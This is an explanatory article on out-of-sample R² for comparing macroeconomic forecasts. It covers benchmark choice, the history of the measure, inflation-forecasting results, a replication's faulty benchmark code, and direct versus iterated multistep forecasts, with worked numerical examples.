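# Out-of-sample R² for comparing point forecasts across horizons in macroeconomics

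## What out-of-sample R² measures and why forecasters use it

Out-of-sample R² measures forecast accuracy by comparing a model's squared errors with those of a simpler benchmark forecast, over periods not used to estimate the model. A value of 0.20 means that the model's average squared error was 20 per cent below the benchmark's, and a negative value means that the benchmark did better. Macroeconomists use this measure, or the similar relative root mean squared error, to rank models that predict inflation, output or unemployment from a month to two years ahead.

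A point forecast is a single predicted value, with no probability distribution around it. The forecast origin is the date when the forecaster makes it, using only the data available then. The horizon, h, is the number of periods from the origin to the date the forecast refers to, so a forecast of June's unemployment rate made in March has a horizon of three months. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Squaring the error makes misses in either direction count alike and gives large misses more than proportionate weight. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, thought this a reasonable assumption for economic forecasting. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of the squared errors over many origins.

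### Replaying the past

Waiting for enough new data to compare two forecasting models could take decades, so economists test the models on historical data. In a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise, the researcher picks a past date t, estimates the model on data up to t, forecasts the value at t+h and records the error. The researcher then moves the origin forward one period, re-estimates the model, and repeats the process until the sample ends. The exercise is called "pseudo" because the researcher already knows the outcomes. Clark and McCracken (2011) point out in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* that the data are also usually today's revised figures, whereas a forecaster working at the time would have had an earlier vintage of GDP at every origin.

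The researcher has to choose the first forecast origin. Suppose there are 200 quarters of data and the first estimation uses 120 of them. That leaves 80 forecasts at a horizon of one quarter but only 73 at a horizon of eight quarters, because the last seven would be for dates after the data end. An earlier first origin yields more forecasts with which to judge accuracy, but it leaves less data for estimation, which makes the coefficients noisier and the forecasts probably worse. Clark and McCracken found little guidance in the literature on the best split.

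The researcher must also choose which data to use at each later origin. With an expanding window (also called the recursive scheme), the researcher uses all the data up to the origin, so the tenth estimation in the example above uses 129 quarters. With a rolling window, the researcher keeps the length at 120 and drops the oldest quarter whenever a new one is added. A rolling window helps when old relationships no longer hold, but otherwise it discards useful data. Clark and McCracken also describe a fixed scheme, in which the researcher estimates the model only once, at the first origin.

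Whatever the window, every number that goes into a forecast has to come from data inside it. For example, *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) uses an expanding window to forecast six quarterly US series, including GDP, inflation and unemployment. Its method, also called LGB+, combines many small decision trees and many small linear corrections. The forecasts tend to sit too close to the historical average, so Goulet Coulombe multiplies them by a correction factor, re-estimated at every step using only the training data. Estimating the factor once on the whole sample would have used future data in earlier forecasts.

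### The formula

Take one target variable and one horizon, a combination that fills one cell in a table of results. Then

**out-of-sample R² = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(benchmark)**

where both averages run over the same held-out periods. Perfect forecasts have an MSE of zero and score 1. A model exactly as accurate as the benchmark scores 0. There is no floor, because a model's errors can be as large as you like, and so the measure runs from minus infinity to 1.

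Many macroeconomic papers instead report the relative RMSE, which is the square root of the same ratio. The out-of-sample R² is 1 minus the square of the relative RMSE, so a relative RMSE of 0.90 gives an R² of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. For small gains the R² is about twice the percentage cut in RMSE, so a 1 per cent cut corresponds to an R² of about 0.02. Goulet Coulombe reports that for unemployment one quarter ahead, over 2007–2019, the RMSE of LGB+ was 33 per cent below that of an autoregression, a model that predicts a series from its own past values. This is an R² of about 0.55. For industrial production the cut was 12 per cent, or an R² of about 0.23.

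A third version, the relative MSE, is the ratio of MSEs without the square root. It is easy to confuse with the relative RMSE because the two look the same on the page. macroforecast's *Evaluation*, a guide to a software package for macroeconomic forecasting, describes the relative MSE as the standard metric in the field and warns users not to confuse the two. An entry of 0.90 corresponds to an R² of 0.19 if it is a relative RMSE and 0.10 if it is a relative MSE.

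This example calculates out-of-sample R² for one-quarter-ahead forecasts of inflation, using four invented quarters of data in per cent. The benchmark is the prevailing mean, the average of all inflation figures up to the forecast origin. We assume a history long enough that this average stays at 2.0 to one decimal place throughout.

| Quarter | Outcome | Benchmark forecast | Model forecast | Benchmark's squared error | Model's squared error |
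|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Mean | | | | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The out-of-sample R² is 1 − 0.75/1.50 = 0.50, and the relative RMSE is the square root of 0.50, about 0.71. The model did worse than the benchmark in two of the four quarters. Its score comes from quarter 3, when inflation jumped and the benchmark missed by two points.

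### Why it can be negative when the ordinary R² cannot

The in-sample R² reported in regression tables has the same form, but the researcher fits and scores the model on the same observations, and the benchmark is the mean of those observations. Least squares with an intercept could reproduce that mean by setting every slope to zero. Because it minimizes the sum of squared errors, it can never do worse than the mean, so the in-sample R² cannot fall below zero. Adding a predictor never lowers it either, since least squares could set the new coefficient to zero.

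Neither guarantee holds out of sample, because the coefficients come from one set of data and the errors from another. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) derives the expected error of the simplest forecast, the average of past observations. If a forecaster uses the average of n independent observations to predict a new one, the expected squared error is the variance of the series times (n+1)/n. The extra 1/n comes from having to estimate the mean. A regression with one useless predictor estimates both an intercept and a slope, which roughly doubles this extra error, so its expected R² against the plain average is about −1/(n+1), or −0.024 with 40 observations.

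A useful predictor can also have a negative out-of-sample R². Clark and McCracken note that a larger model can have a higher MSE than a smaller one even when the larger model is true, if there is too little data to estimate its coefficients precisely. A negative out-of-sample R² therefore shows that a forecaster with that much data would have done better using the benchmark, but it does not show that the predictor is irrelevant.

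### Where the measure came from

Several fields arrived at this ratio more or less separately. In economics it goes back to the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil, whose 1966 book *Applied economic forecasting* has a chapter on measuring the accuracy of point predictions. Two different "inequality coefficients" carry Theil's name, usually written U1 and U2, and textbooks have mixed them up ever since. *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients*, the Economics Network's guide for economics teachers, shows that U1 can rate worse forecasts as better. In its example, the outcome alternates between −1 and 1. One set of forecasts is zero in every period but the last and has an MSE of 0.98. Another is always three times the outcome and has an MSE of 4. U1, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, is 0.96 for the first set and 0.50 for the second, even though the second set's forecasts are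 worse in every period.

U2 gives the right result, 0.50 for the first set of forecasts and 1.00 for the second, because it divides by the error of a no-change forecast, which repeats the last observed value. U2 can be calculated on plain errors here, which makes it a relative RMSE with a no-change benchmark. One minus its square is an out-of-sample R², about 0.75 for the first set and exactly 0 for the second.

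Mincer and Zarnowitz generalised Theil's idea in 1969 by dividing a forecast's MSE by the MSE of any cheap alternative method. They used an autoregression as the alternative. They argued that a forecast costs money, and its return is the error it removes beyond what anyone could remove by extrapolating the series.

A year later the hydrologists Nash and Sutcliffe (1970), in *River Flow Forecasting Through Conceptual Models Part I*, proposed the same quantity for models that predict river flow from rainfall. They called it the efficiency of a model, wrote it R², and used the mean of the observed flows as the no-model benchmark. That mean covers the evaluation period itself, so no forecaster could have known it in advance. In the four-quarter inflation example above, this choice would raise the benchmark from 2.0 to 2.5 and lower the score from 0.50 to 0.40. Even so, by 2009 the measure was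 one of the two criteria hydrologists used most (Gupta et al., 2009). *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology* (2025) attributes part of its success to a committee that recommended it, with two other metrics, in 1990.

Meteorologists use the term skill for a forecast's accuracy relative to a reference forecast, which the glossary of the American Meteorological Society says can be random chance, climatology (the long-run average) or persistence (no change in the weather). Economists call the last two the mean forecast and the no-change forecast. A skill score is generally the difference between the forecast's score and the reference's, divided by the difference between a perfect score and the reference's. For squared error a perfect score is zero, so the skill score simplifies to 1 − MSE(forecast)/MSE(reference). Murphy (1988), in *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error*,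 worked through several versions with climatological references, using real forecasts of rain and minimum temperature.

The version of out-of-sample R² that became standard in finance came out of a debate over whether stock returns are predictable. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch had argued that regressions of stock returns on variables such as dividend yields and interest rates almost always forecast worse than the historical average return. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, responded with an out-of-sample R² whose benchmark is the prevailing mean, recalculated at each forecast origin, so that readers could compare it with the in-sample R². They acknowledged in a note that if returns are truly unpredictable, the expected value of this R² is negative, so even a zero is weak evidence of predictability.

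Out-of-sample R² values for stock return forecasts are tiny by a macroeconomist's standards. One of Campbell and Thompson's predictors, the ratio of smoothed earnings to price, had a monthly value of 0.43 per cent. They argued that this was still useful because they calculated that an investor who used the predictor could raise a portfolio's average monthly return by about a third. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists 1,327 citations of their paper, *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, and out-of-sample R² is still the main measure reported in the field. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports values of up to 5.41 per cent at a one-month horizon for a blend of two forecast-combination methods, each of which has a negative value on its own.

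### What the ratio adds, and what it leaves alone

The most obvious advantage of out-of-sample R² is that it has no units. Mincer and Zarnowitz scored several sets of annual business forecasts for 1953–63. One set had an MSE of 78 for gross national product, in squared billions of dollars, and 22 for industrial production, in squared index points, so the two MSEs can't be meaningfully compared. Their autoregressions had MSEs of 237 and 92. Relative to these, the forecasts had an out-of-sample R² of 0.67 for gross national product and 0.77 for industrial production, which are at least on the same scale.

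The ratio helps even when the units are the same. The same forecasters' MSE for consumption was 30, also in squared billions of dollars and less than half their figure for national product. But consumption is a smooth series, so the autoregression alone had an MSE of 35, and the R² was only 0.14. A rival set of forecasts scored −0.18 for national product and −1.86 for consumption. A reader can tell from the negative signs, without knowing the scale of 1950s consumer spending, that those forecasters would have done better with the autoregression.

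A unit-free measure is nearly essential for pooling results over many series. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) compared models in a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise covering five US variables, five horizons and almost 40 years. To find out which model features, such as nonlinearity, improve forecasts, they regressed each model's scores on its features. Raw squared errors would have given coefficients in different units for each series, so they used an R² instead and could read each coefficient as a gain in out-of-sample R².

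Within a single cell, though, none of this makes any difference to who wins. Take two models, A and B, with the same target, horizon, benchmark and held-out periods. Subtracting one score from the other gives

**R²(A) − R²(B) = (MSE(B) − MSE(A)) / MSE(benchmark)**

The denominator is positive and the same for both models, so the model with the lower MSE always has the higher R². A different benchmark would change the gap between the scores and could make both negative, but it would not change their ranking. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) makes the general point that skill scores preserve the ranking of predictions. Relative RMSE also preserves it.

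This holds only if the held-out periods are the same. The macroforecast package scores each model on the dates for which both that model and the benchmark have forecasts, so a model whose data begin late is scored on fewer dates, and the package issues a warning. Suppose a second model in the inflation example starts in quarter 3 and forecasts 2.8 and then 2.4. Its squared errors are 1.44 and 0.16, for an MSE of 0.80, which is worse than the first model's 0.75. But the benchmark's MSE over those two quarters was 2.00, so the second model's R² is 0.60, higher than the first model's 0.50. On the two quarters they share, the first model's R² is 0.88.

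When all models are compared against the same benchmark on the same sample for a given variable and horizon, R² and MSE rank them identically. The rankings can differ only when forecasters combine results across variables or horizons. Averaging MSEs lets the variables and horizons with the largest errors dominate. Averaging R² first divides each MSE by the benchmark's MSE for the same variable and horizon, which changes how much each result counts.

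## How the choice of benchmark changes the number

Changing the benchmark never changes which model wins a cell, but it rescales every score in the cell. The rule for moving from one benchmark to another is

**1 − R²(new) = (1 − R²(old)) × MSE(old benchmark) / MSE(new benchmark)**

If the new benchmark is less accurate than the old one, the ratio on the right is below 1 and every model's R² rises. The four-quarter inflation example shows how much R² can change. The model's MSE was 0.75, whatever the benchmark. Suppose that inflation was 2.0 per cent in the quarter before the example starts, so the no-change forecast for quarter 1 is also 2.0 per cent.

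| Benchmark | Its forecasts for the four quarters | Its MSE | The model's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7.50 | 0.90 |
| No-change | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 4.50 | 0.83 |
| Prevailing mean | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the test period | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.40 |

### Zero and the prevailing mean

A positive R² against zero means that the model did better than forecasting zero every time. That is easy for the level of inflation, but it is a meaningful test for a series that moves around zero, such as the monthly return on a share. When the target is a change, forecasting zero means forecasting that the level will stay the same.

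A positive R² against the prevailing mean shows that the model forecast better than the average of the data available at the time. Campbell and Thompson used this benchmark for the stock market as a whole. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, forecast the monthly returns of individual US stocks and used a benchmark of zero instead, because a single stock's average past return is a very noisy forecast.

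If returns are independent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the prevailing mean of n past observations has an expected squared error of σ² + σ²/n, while a forecast of zero has an expected squared error of σ² + μ². Zero is therefore the better forecast when n is smaller than (σ/μ)². For a share with a mean monthly return of 1 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 per cent, this threshold is 225 months, or almost 19 years. For a market index with a mean of 0.6 per cent and a standard deviation of 4.5 per cent, it is about 56 months.

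Gu, Kelly and Xiu reported that scoring against the historical mean would have raised the monthly R² of all their methods by about three percentage points. Their best models scored about 0.4 per cent against a forecast of zero, so most of the higher R² would have come from the historical mean being a weak benchmark.

Finance researchers have largely kept this division. Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, describe the usual benchmark as zero for single stocks and the historical mean for an index. Feng and colleagues use the historical mean, and among the single predictors they tested, only the dividend-price ratio beat it robustly.

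*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) also uses a historical average, but one that covers only the model's rolling training window. A short window can raise R² even if the forecaster cannot predict when returns will be high or low. A forecaster who knew only the true mean would have an expected R² of about 1/(n+1) against an average of n observations. For a 12-month window that is 0.077, many times larger than the values that stock-return studies usually report.

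When out-of-sample R² is close to zero, the choice of benchmark can decide its sign. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, report an R² of −0.03 per cent for CatBoost, a method that combines decision trees, when it forecasts daily US stock returns from a year of past returns. Against a benchmark with an MSE 0.1 per cent higher, the same forecasts would have an R² of about +0.07 per cent.

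### The mean of the test period

Some researchers apply the in-sample formula to held-out data and use the mean of the test period as the benchmark, as Nash and Sutcliffe did for river flows. A forecaster could not have used this mean, because it depends on future outcomes. It also has the lowest squared error of any constant over the test period, so no constant forecast can beat it.

Hindsight gives the test-period mean a large advantage when the test period is short. With n independent observations, the expected average squared deviation from their own mean is (n−1)/n times the variance. A forecaster who always predicted the true mean would therefore have an R² of about −1/(n−1), which is −0.33 with four observations and −0.01 with 80. A positive R² against the test-period mean shows that the forecasts tracked some of the variation within the period, but a negative one does not show that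 a forecaster could have done better with a simple average.

Roshka (2026), in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, reports R² against two benchmarks. The data are 93 quarterly series, mostly US firms' investment ratios expressed as ranks between 0 and 1, with some macroeconomic and institutional series. Roshka compared a model that treats all the series together with one that adds separate models for groups of similar series, over the test years 2015–2024. With the test-period mean as the stated benchmark, R² was 0.630 for the first model and 0.677 for the second, a difference of 0.047. With the training-period mean, the scores were 0.461 and 0.528, a difference of 0.067. The forecasts were the same in both cases, and the second model scored higher in all ten test years with either benchmark.

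However, the shift is the opposite of what Roshka's definition implies. Roshka defines the test-period mean separately for each series, and that mean gives the smallest possible denominator, so moving to the training mean should have raised both scores and narrowed the gap. Squaring the reported RMSEs, 0.176 and 0.164, and dividing by 1 − 0.630 and 1 − 0.677 gives a denominator of about 0.083 in both cases. This is 1/12, the variance of ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 around a single mean of 0.5. The headline scores were therefore probably measured against one mean for the whole panel, which is easier to beat than each series' own average.

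Under both conventions, the second model's MSE is 12 to 13 per cent below the first's. This percentage is the second model's R² with the first as its benchmark. In a paper that compares two models, it is more useful than the difference between their separate R² values.

### No-change forecasts and autoregressions

A positive R² against the no-change forecast shows that the model predicted some of the movement in the series. How hard this is depends on how persistent the series is. Let σ² be the variance of the series and ρ the correlation between its value at the forecast origin and its value at the target date. The no-change forecast has an MSE of 2σ²(1−ρ) and the mean has an MSE of about σ², so the no-change forecast is better only if ρ is above 0.5. For the monthly unemployment rate, ρ is far above 0.5 at short horizons, while for quarterly GDP growth it is usually below 0.5. Since ρ tends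 to fall as the horizon lengthens, the benchmark that is harder to beat may switch from the no-change forecast to the mean.

An autoregression estimates how much of the last value to carry forward. With one lag and a known coefficient, its MSE is σ²(1−ρ²), which is never higher than that of the mean or the no-change forecast. If ρ is 0.9, its R² against the mean is 0.81, purely because the series changes slowly. A positive R² against an autoregression is therefore more informative, because it shows that other variables or a more flexible model improved on a linear forecast from the series' own history. In Roshka's panel, a separate autoregression for each series already has an R² of 0.594, so the best model's 0.677 falls to about 0.20 when those autoregressions are the benchmark.

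Cai and colleagues forecast daily changes in Singapore's electricity price and scored the same models against four benchmarks. Their generalised linear model had an R² of 43.70 per cent against the mean, 43.70 per cent against zero, 36.85 per cent against the lagged price and 27.66 per cent against a one-lag autoregression. The first two are the same because the average daily change is close to zero.

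Their boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, scored slightly below the linear model against the mean (43.66 per cent) but slightly above it against the autoregression (28.83 per cent). A change of benchmark alone can't produce this reversal, because by the rule at the start of this section, 1 − R² must change by the same factor for every model. Here it rises by 28.5 per cent for the linear model and 26.3 per cent for the trees, so something else must differ between the columns, perhaps the periods scored or the way the scores were averaged. Cai and colleagues interpret similar reversals as evidence about which methods cope best when predictors are weak, but that interpretation can hold only if something other than the denominator causes the reversals.

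### Factor models and surveys

A factor model condenses a large dataset, often more than a hundred monthly series, into a few indices, called factors, and adds them to an autoregression. A positive R² against a factor model shows that the new model captures something in the data that a linear summary missed. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux, Stevanovic and Surprenant (2021) used a factor model with eight factors and 12 lags as the benchmark in *Macroeconomic data transformations matter*. In their results for unemployment, a plain autoregression had an RMSE 4 to 11 per cent higher than the factor model's, depending on the horizon. A model with the same RMSE as the factor model would therefore have an R² of 0 against it and about 0.08 to 0.19 against the autoregression.

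Researchers can use any model as the benchmark, including a simpler version of the one they are testing. For example, the guide to macroforecast uses a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with a basic set of predictors as the benchmark for random forests with extra predictors. A positive R² then measures how much the extra predictors improve the forecasts, but does not show whether random forests are a good choice.

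A survey benchmark is the average forecast of a group of professionals, who use news, judgement and their own models. The best known in the United States is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. A positive R² against it is strong evidence for the model if the model had no more information than the respondents. They answer in the second month of the quarter, before the price index for the first month comes out, so a model that used the whole quarter's price data would have an unfair advantage.

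### Why inflation benchmarks became hard to beat

For decades the standard way to forecast inflation was the Phillips curve, a relationship in which low unemployment predicts rising inflation. *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compares three sets of such forecasts, from a textbook model, two more elaborate models and the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, with a naive forecast. The naive forecast is that inflation over the next year will be the same as over the last year. Over 15 years, none of the three sets was more accurate than the naive forecast.

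Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, ran a longer pseudo-out-of-sample exercise, split at 1984. They used an autoregression as the benchmark and also evaluated the naive forecast, so their relative MSEs can be converted into R² against either. The table gives R² against both for a Phillips curve that uses the unemployment rate to forecast inflation in the GDP price index.

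| Period | Horizon | R² against autoregression | R² against naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–83 | 1 quarter | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 1970–83 | 4 quarters | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 1984–2004 | 1 quarter | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1984–2004 | 4 quarters | −0.48 | −0.66 |

At the four-quarter horizon, the RMSE of the Phillips curve forecasts was 58 per cent lower after 1984 than before. Their R² still turned negative because the benchmarks improved even more, with the autoregression's RMSE falling from 1.89 percentage points to 0.62. This is why Stock and Watson wrote that inflation had become "both harder and easier to forecast".

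They explained the change by splitting inflation into a trend and temporary noise. The size of the noise stayed about the same, but the typical quarterly shock to the trend fell from nearly 1.5 percentage points in the 1970s and early 1980s to below 0.2 by the end of their data in 2004. When the trend hardly moves, the best forecast is close to an average of several recent quarters, and the naive forecast is close to that average at the one-year horizon. An autoregression with a few lags can't reproduce the average well, and after 1984 its out-of-sample R² against the naive forecast was −0.12 at four quarters. A researcher who used only the autoregression as the benchmark would have chosen one that was easy to beat.

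Stock and Watson thought it imprudent to adopt any benchmark with fixed parameters, including the naive forecast, because the behaviour of inflation could change again, as it did in the surge after 2020. They instead proposed the unobserved components model with stochastic volatility, which keeps re-estimating the relative size of trend and noise shocks. It has since become a common benchmark itself.

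Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared a large set of methods and found that surveys of professional forecasters beat the models, often by a wide margin. A simple rule that draws a smooth path from the survey's estimate for the current quarter to its long-run forecast did about as well as the surveys. Much of the surveys' advantage therefore seems to come from their estimates of where inflation is now and where it will settle.

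Later results depend heavily on which of these benchmarks the researchers chose. In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues forecast monthly US inflation for 1990–2015 with 122 variables. They found that machine-learning methods, above all random forests, beat the no-change forecast, an autoregression and the unobserved components model, reducing MSE by up to 30 per cent, which is an R² of up to 0.30. Economists had long found these benchmarks hard to beat, but all three use only past inflation. The paper's factor models were less accurate than the no-change forecast for inflation over the next 12 months.

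*Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (Bargman, Medda and Sharma, 2026) tested 3,968 combinations of factors on US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, using data from 1983 to early 2025. Its versions of the Phillips curve reliably beat traditional ones six to eight quarters ahead, but it claims only a greater chance of beating a benchmark based on past inflation alone.

Survey respondents revise their inflation forecasts too slowly, especially those for later quarters. The model in *Beating the “pros” with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts* (Alves, Carvalho and Areosa, 2026) estimates this delay and corrects for it. Over 2006–2023, its current-quarter forecasts had an MSE about 50 per cent below that of the survey average, an R² of about 0.50 against that benchmark. At longer horizons the two were about equally accurate. The survey average is the strongest benchmark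 for inflation, and this model beat it in the current quarter, but the result gives no reason to think that a model without the survey could do so.

### When the benchmark is faulty

Researchers have to program and estimate most benchmarks, and their code can contain mistakes. macroforecast's *Replicating Goulet Coulombe et al. (2021)* describes an attempt to reproduce the 2021 paper's results with different software. The replication covered ten US monthly series and six horizons. The difference in relative RMSE between the replication and the original grew with the horizon, from about 0.03 at one month to about 0.17 at 24 months. Most of the difference came from the benchmark rather than the random forest, which had seemed the likely cause because the original used different code for it.

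For unemployment, the target was the average monthly change over the next h months. The factor model was supposed to predict this average from the latest monthly data. Instead, the code relied on the latest known value of the average, which at a 24-month horizon covers the previous two years, and carried it forward almost unchanged. The forecasts varied as much as the outcomes but had almost no correlation with them. With ρ equal to 0, the no-change formula above gives an MSE of twice the variance of the target, so the benchmark was worse than a constant forecast. Its RMSE for unemployment 24 months ahead was 0.1016, against 0.068 in the original paper.

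Correcting this brought the RMSE down to 0.0726 and exposed a second fault. The code that selected data for the factors skipped every column whose name marked it as a lag, which in this set-up was every column, so the factor model had no factors and was just an autoregression. The fault showed up in the relative RMSE of the plain autoregression, which was exactly 1.000 for every series at every horizon, whereas the original paper had 1.04 to 1.11 for unemployment. With the factors restored, the benchmark's RMSE was 0.0665, about 2 per cent below the published figure.

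The first fault would have raised the R² of any sound model scored against that benchmark. The correct benchmark's MSE was 43 per cent of the faulty one's, since (0.0665/0.1016)² is 0.43. A model exactly as accurate as the correct benchmark should score 0, but it scores 0.57 against the faulty one. A poor model with a true R² of −0.50 scores 0.36. Differences between models shrink, so a lead of 0.10 becomes 0.04. The fault is easy to miss because the models keep the same ranking, and a table in which every model comfortably beats the benchmark looks like good news.

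A correctly coded benchmark can also be the wrong one for the comparison. The 2021 paper forecast each average in two ways, directly and by averaging separate forecasts for each month along the way, and scored both against the direct factor model. The replication at first scored the month-by-month forecasts against a month-by-month factor model, which was much less accurate than the direct one for volatile series such as housing starts. For housing starts 24 months ahead, the autoregression's month-by-month forecasts had a relative RMSE of 0.89 (an R² of 0.21) against that benchmark, but about 1.57 (an R² of −1.46) against the direct factor model. The 2021 paper reported a relative RMSE of 1.48.

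After these corrections, the autoregression's relative RMSE was within 0.10 of the published value in 51 of the 60 cells for direct forecasts. The developers could trace the faults because the original appendix printed the factor model's RMSE in the units of each series, next to the ratios. From the ratios alone, they could not have told whether the faults were in the models or the benchmark.

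## Computing the measure several steps ahead

The errors in that replication grew with the horizon because forecasting several periods ahead requires choices that forecasting one month ahead does not. The researcher has to decide exactly what to predict, choose a method for forecasting that far ahead, and track which data existed at each forecast origin.

### The calculation

For one variable and one horizon h, the calculation has seven steps.

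1. Choose a formula for the target and the data release that will supply the outcomes.
2. At each forecast origin t, estimate every model on the data available then and forecast the target.
3. Forecast the same target from the same origin with the benchmark.
4. Label each forecast with the date of its outcome, t+h, and match it to that outcome.
5. Keep only the outcome dates for which the benchmark and every model have a forecast.
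6. For each model and for the benchmark, square the errors and add them up.
7. Divide the model's sum by the benchmark's sum and subtract the result from 1.

The benchmark in step 3 has to use data as recent as the models use. An early version of the macroforecast replication re-estimated everything only once every 24 months, at 19 of the 456 origins. The benchmark autoregression forecasts from the end of its own training data, so between those dates it used figures up to two years old. This would inflate the out-of-sample R² of any model that used current data.

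The horizon labels in step 4 depend on the month the researcher counts from. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) test a small neural network on 123 monthly US series and label the month of the data release h = 0. Most series in the release end one month earlier, so a researcher who counts from the last observation would call the paper's h = 0 forecast one month ahead and its h = 1 forecast two months ahead.

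Step 5 can discard a lot of data. Two of the random forests in the macroforecast replication needed a series on new orders that begins in 1992. The code kept only the dates that all models shared, so it scored every model in all 600 cells on 1992–2017 instead of 1980–2017, without warning. The package no longer requires shared dates, which restores the lost years but can distort a ranking, as in the four-quarter inflation example. It is safer to leave out the models with short histories, or to rank them in a second table that covers only the shared dates.

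### Three targets

Let Y be the logarithm of a series such as the price level, or the rate itself for unemployment. Economists use three main targets:

- the value in period t+h, for example inflation in that month: **Y(t+h) − Y(t+h−1)**
- average growth from t to t+h: **(Y(t+h) − Y(t)) / h**
- the cumulative change: **Y(t+h) − Y(t)**

The cumulative change is h times average growth, so if the forecasts are scaled in the same way, both MSEs rise by a factor of h² and R² stays the same. Forecasting the level Y(t+h) gives the same errors as forecasting the cumulative change, because Y(t) is known at the forecast origin. The benchmark has to be converted too, by multiplying the prevailing mean of past growth by h and adding Y(t). Using the prevailing mean of past levels instead would give a very poor forecast of a series such as the price level.

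R² depends on whether the forecast target is a single period or an average over the whole path. In this invented example, a model forecasts annualized monthly inflation from four origins two months apart. At each origin, it forecasts the same rate for each of the next two months. The benchmark always forecasts 2 per cent.

| Origin | Model's forecast | Month 1 | Month 2 | Two-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
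| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Model's squared errors, summed | | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Benchmark's squared errors, summed | | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| R² | | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.86 |

The model has the same information in all three columns. Its R² is about twice as high for the average because averaging partly cancels the monthly surprises but not the part the model predicted correctly.

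Suppose the predictable part of growth is the same in every month of the path and has variance S, and each month adds independent noise with variance N. The R² against the mean is then S/(S+N) for any single month and S/(S+N/h) for the h-month average. With S = 1, N = 4 and h = 12, these are 0.20 and 0.75. If only the first month is predictable, averaging lowers R² from 0.20 for that month to 0.02 for the 12-month average.

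Averaging smooths the target more for some series than for others. If monthly changes were independent, the standard deviation of a 24-month average would be 4.9 times smaller than that of a single month's change. In the macroforecast data for 1980–2017, it is only 1.4 times smaller for employment growth, which is persistent, and 2.4 times smaller for the change in unemployment. For housing starts it is 6.2 times smaller, because a jump in one month tends to reverse in the next.

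The choice of target may explain a disagreement over inflation. In the 2021 paper that macroforecast replicated, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that a few factors alone were usually the best inputs for forecasting inflation. They contrast this with the findings of Medeiros and colleagues, and say the main difference is that the Medeiros team estimated and scored its models on single months.

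A researcher can also change the target by accident. The 2021 paper used FRED-MD, a public database of more than 100 monthly US series, each of which comes with a recommended transformation. The one for consumer prices is to difference the logarithm twice, which gives the change in inflation. An earlier attempt at the replication applied this to the target as well as the predictors, and so forecast the change in inflation instead of inflation. Over 1980–2017, monthly inflation averaged 0.257 per cent, while its change from month to month averaged −0.002 percentage points.

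### Direct and iterated forecasts

Researchers make an iterated forecast by estimating a model that predicts one period ahead, then feeding each forecast back in as if it were data until they reach t+h. They make a direct forecast by estimating a separate model for each horizon, regressing the h-period target on what was known h periods earlier.

Iteration magnifies mistakes in the one-step model. If an autoregression with one lag has a true coefficient of 0.90, the forecast 12 months ahead should keep 28 per cent of the series' current distance from its mean, since 0.90¹² is 0.28. If the researcher estimates the coefficient as 0.95, the forecast keeps 54 per cent. A direct regression estimates the 12-month coefficient itself, so it does not depend on the one-step model being right. But it has fewer complete observations, and each includes 12 months of surprises, so its estimates are noisier.

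Much of the theoretical literature favoured direct forecasts, on the grounds that simple one-step models are rarely correct. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested this in a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise on 170 monthly US series for 1959–2002, mostly with forecasts from 1979 onwards. They used two fixed numbers of lags and two criteria that weigh fit against the number of lags (BIC, which tends to choose few, and AIC, which allows more). The table gives the direct forecast's MSE divided by the iterated forecast's MSE, averaged over the 170 series.

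| Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Chosen by BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Chosen by AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

Iterated and direct forecasts differed little in accuracy up to a year ahead, but at two years the iterated forecasts were more accurate with every lag rule. In a tenth of the series, the direct forecast's MSE at two years was at least 20 per cent higher than the iterated forecast's. Marcellino and colleagues concluded that the noise in direct estimates outweighs the errors they avoid. In line with this, direct forecasts did slightly better in the second half of the test period, when there were more data for estimation.

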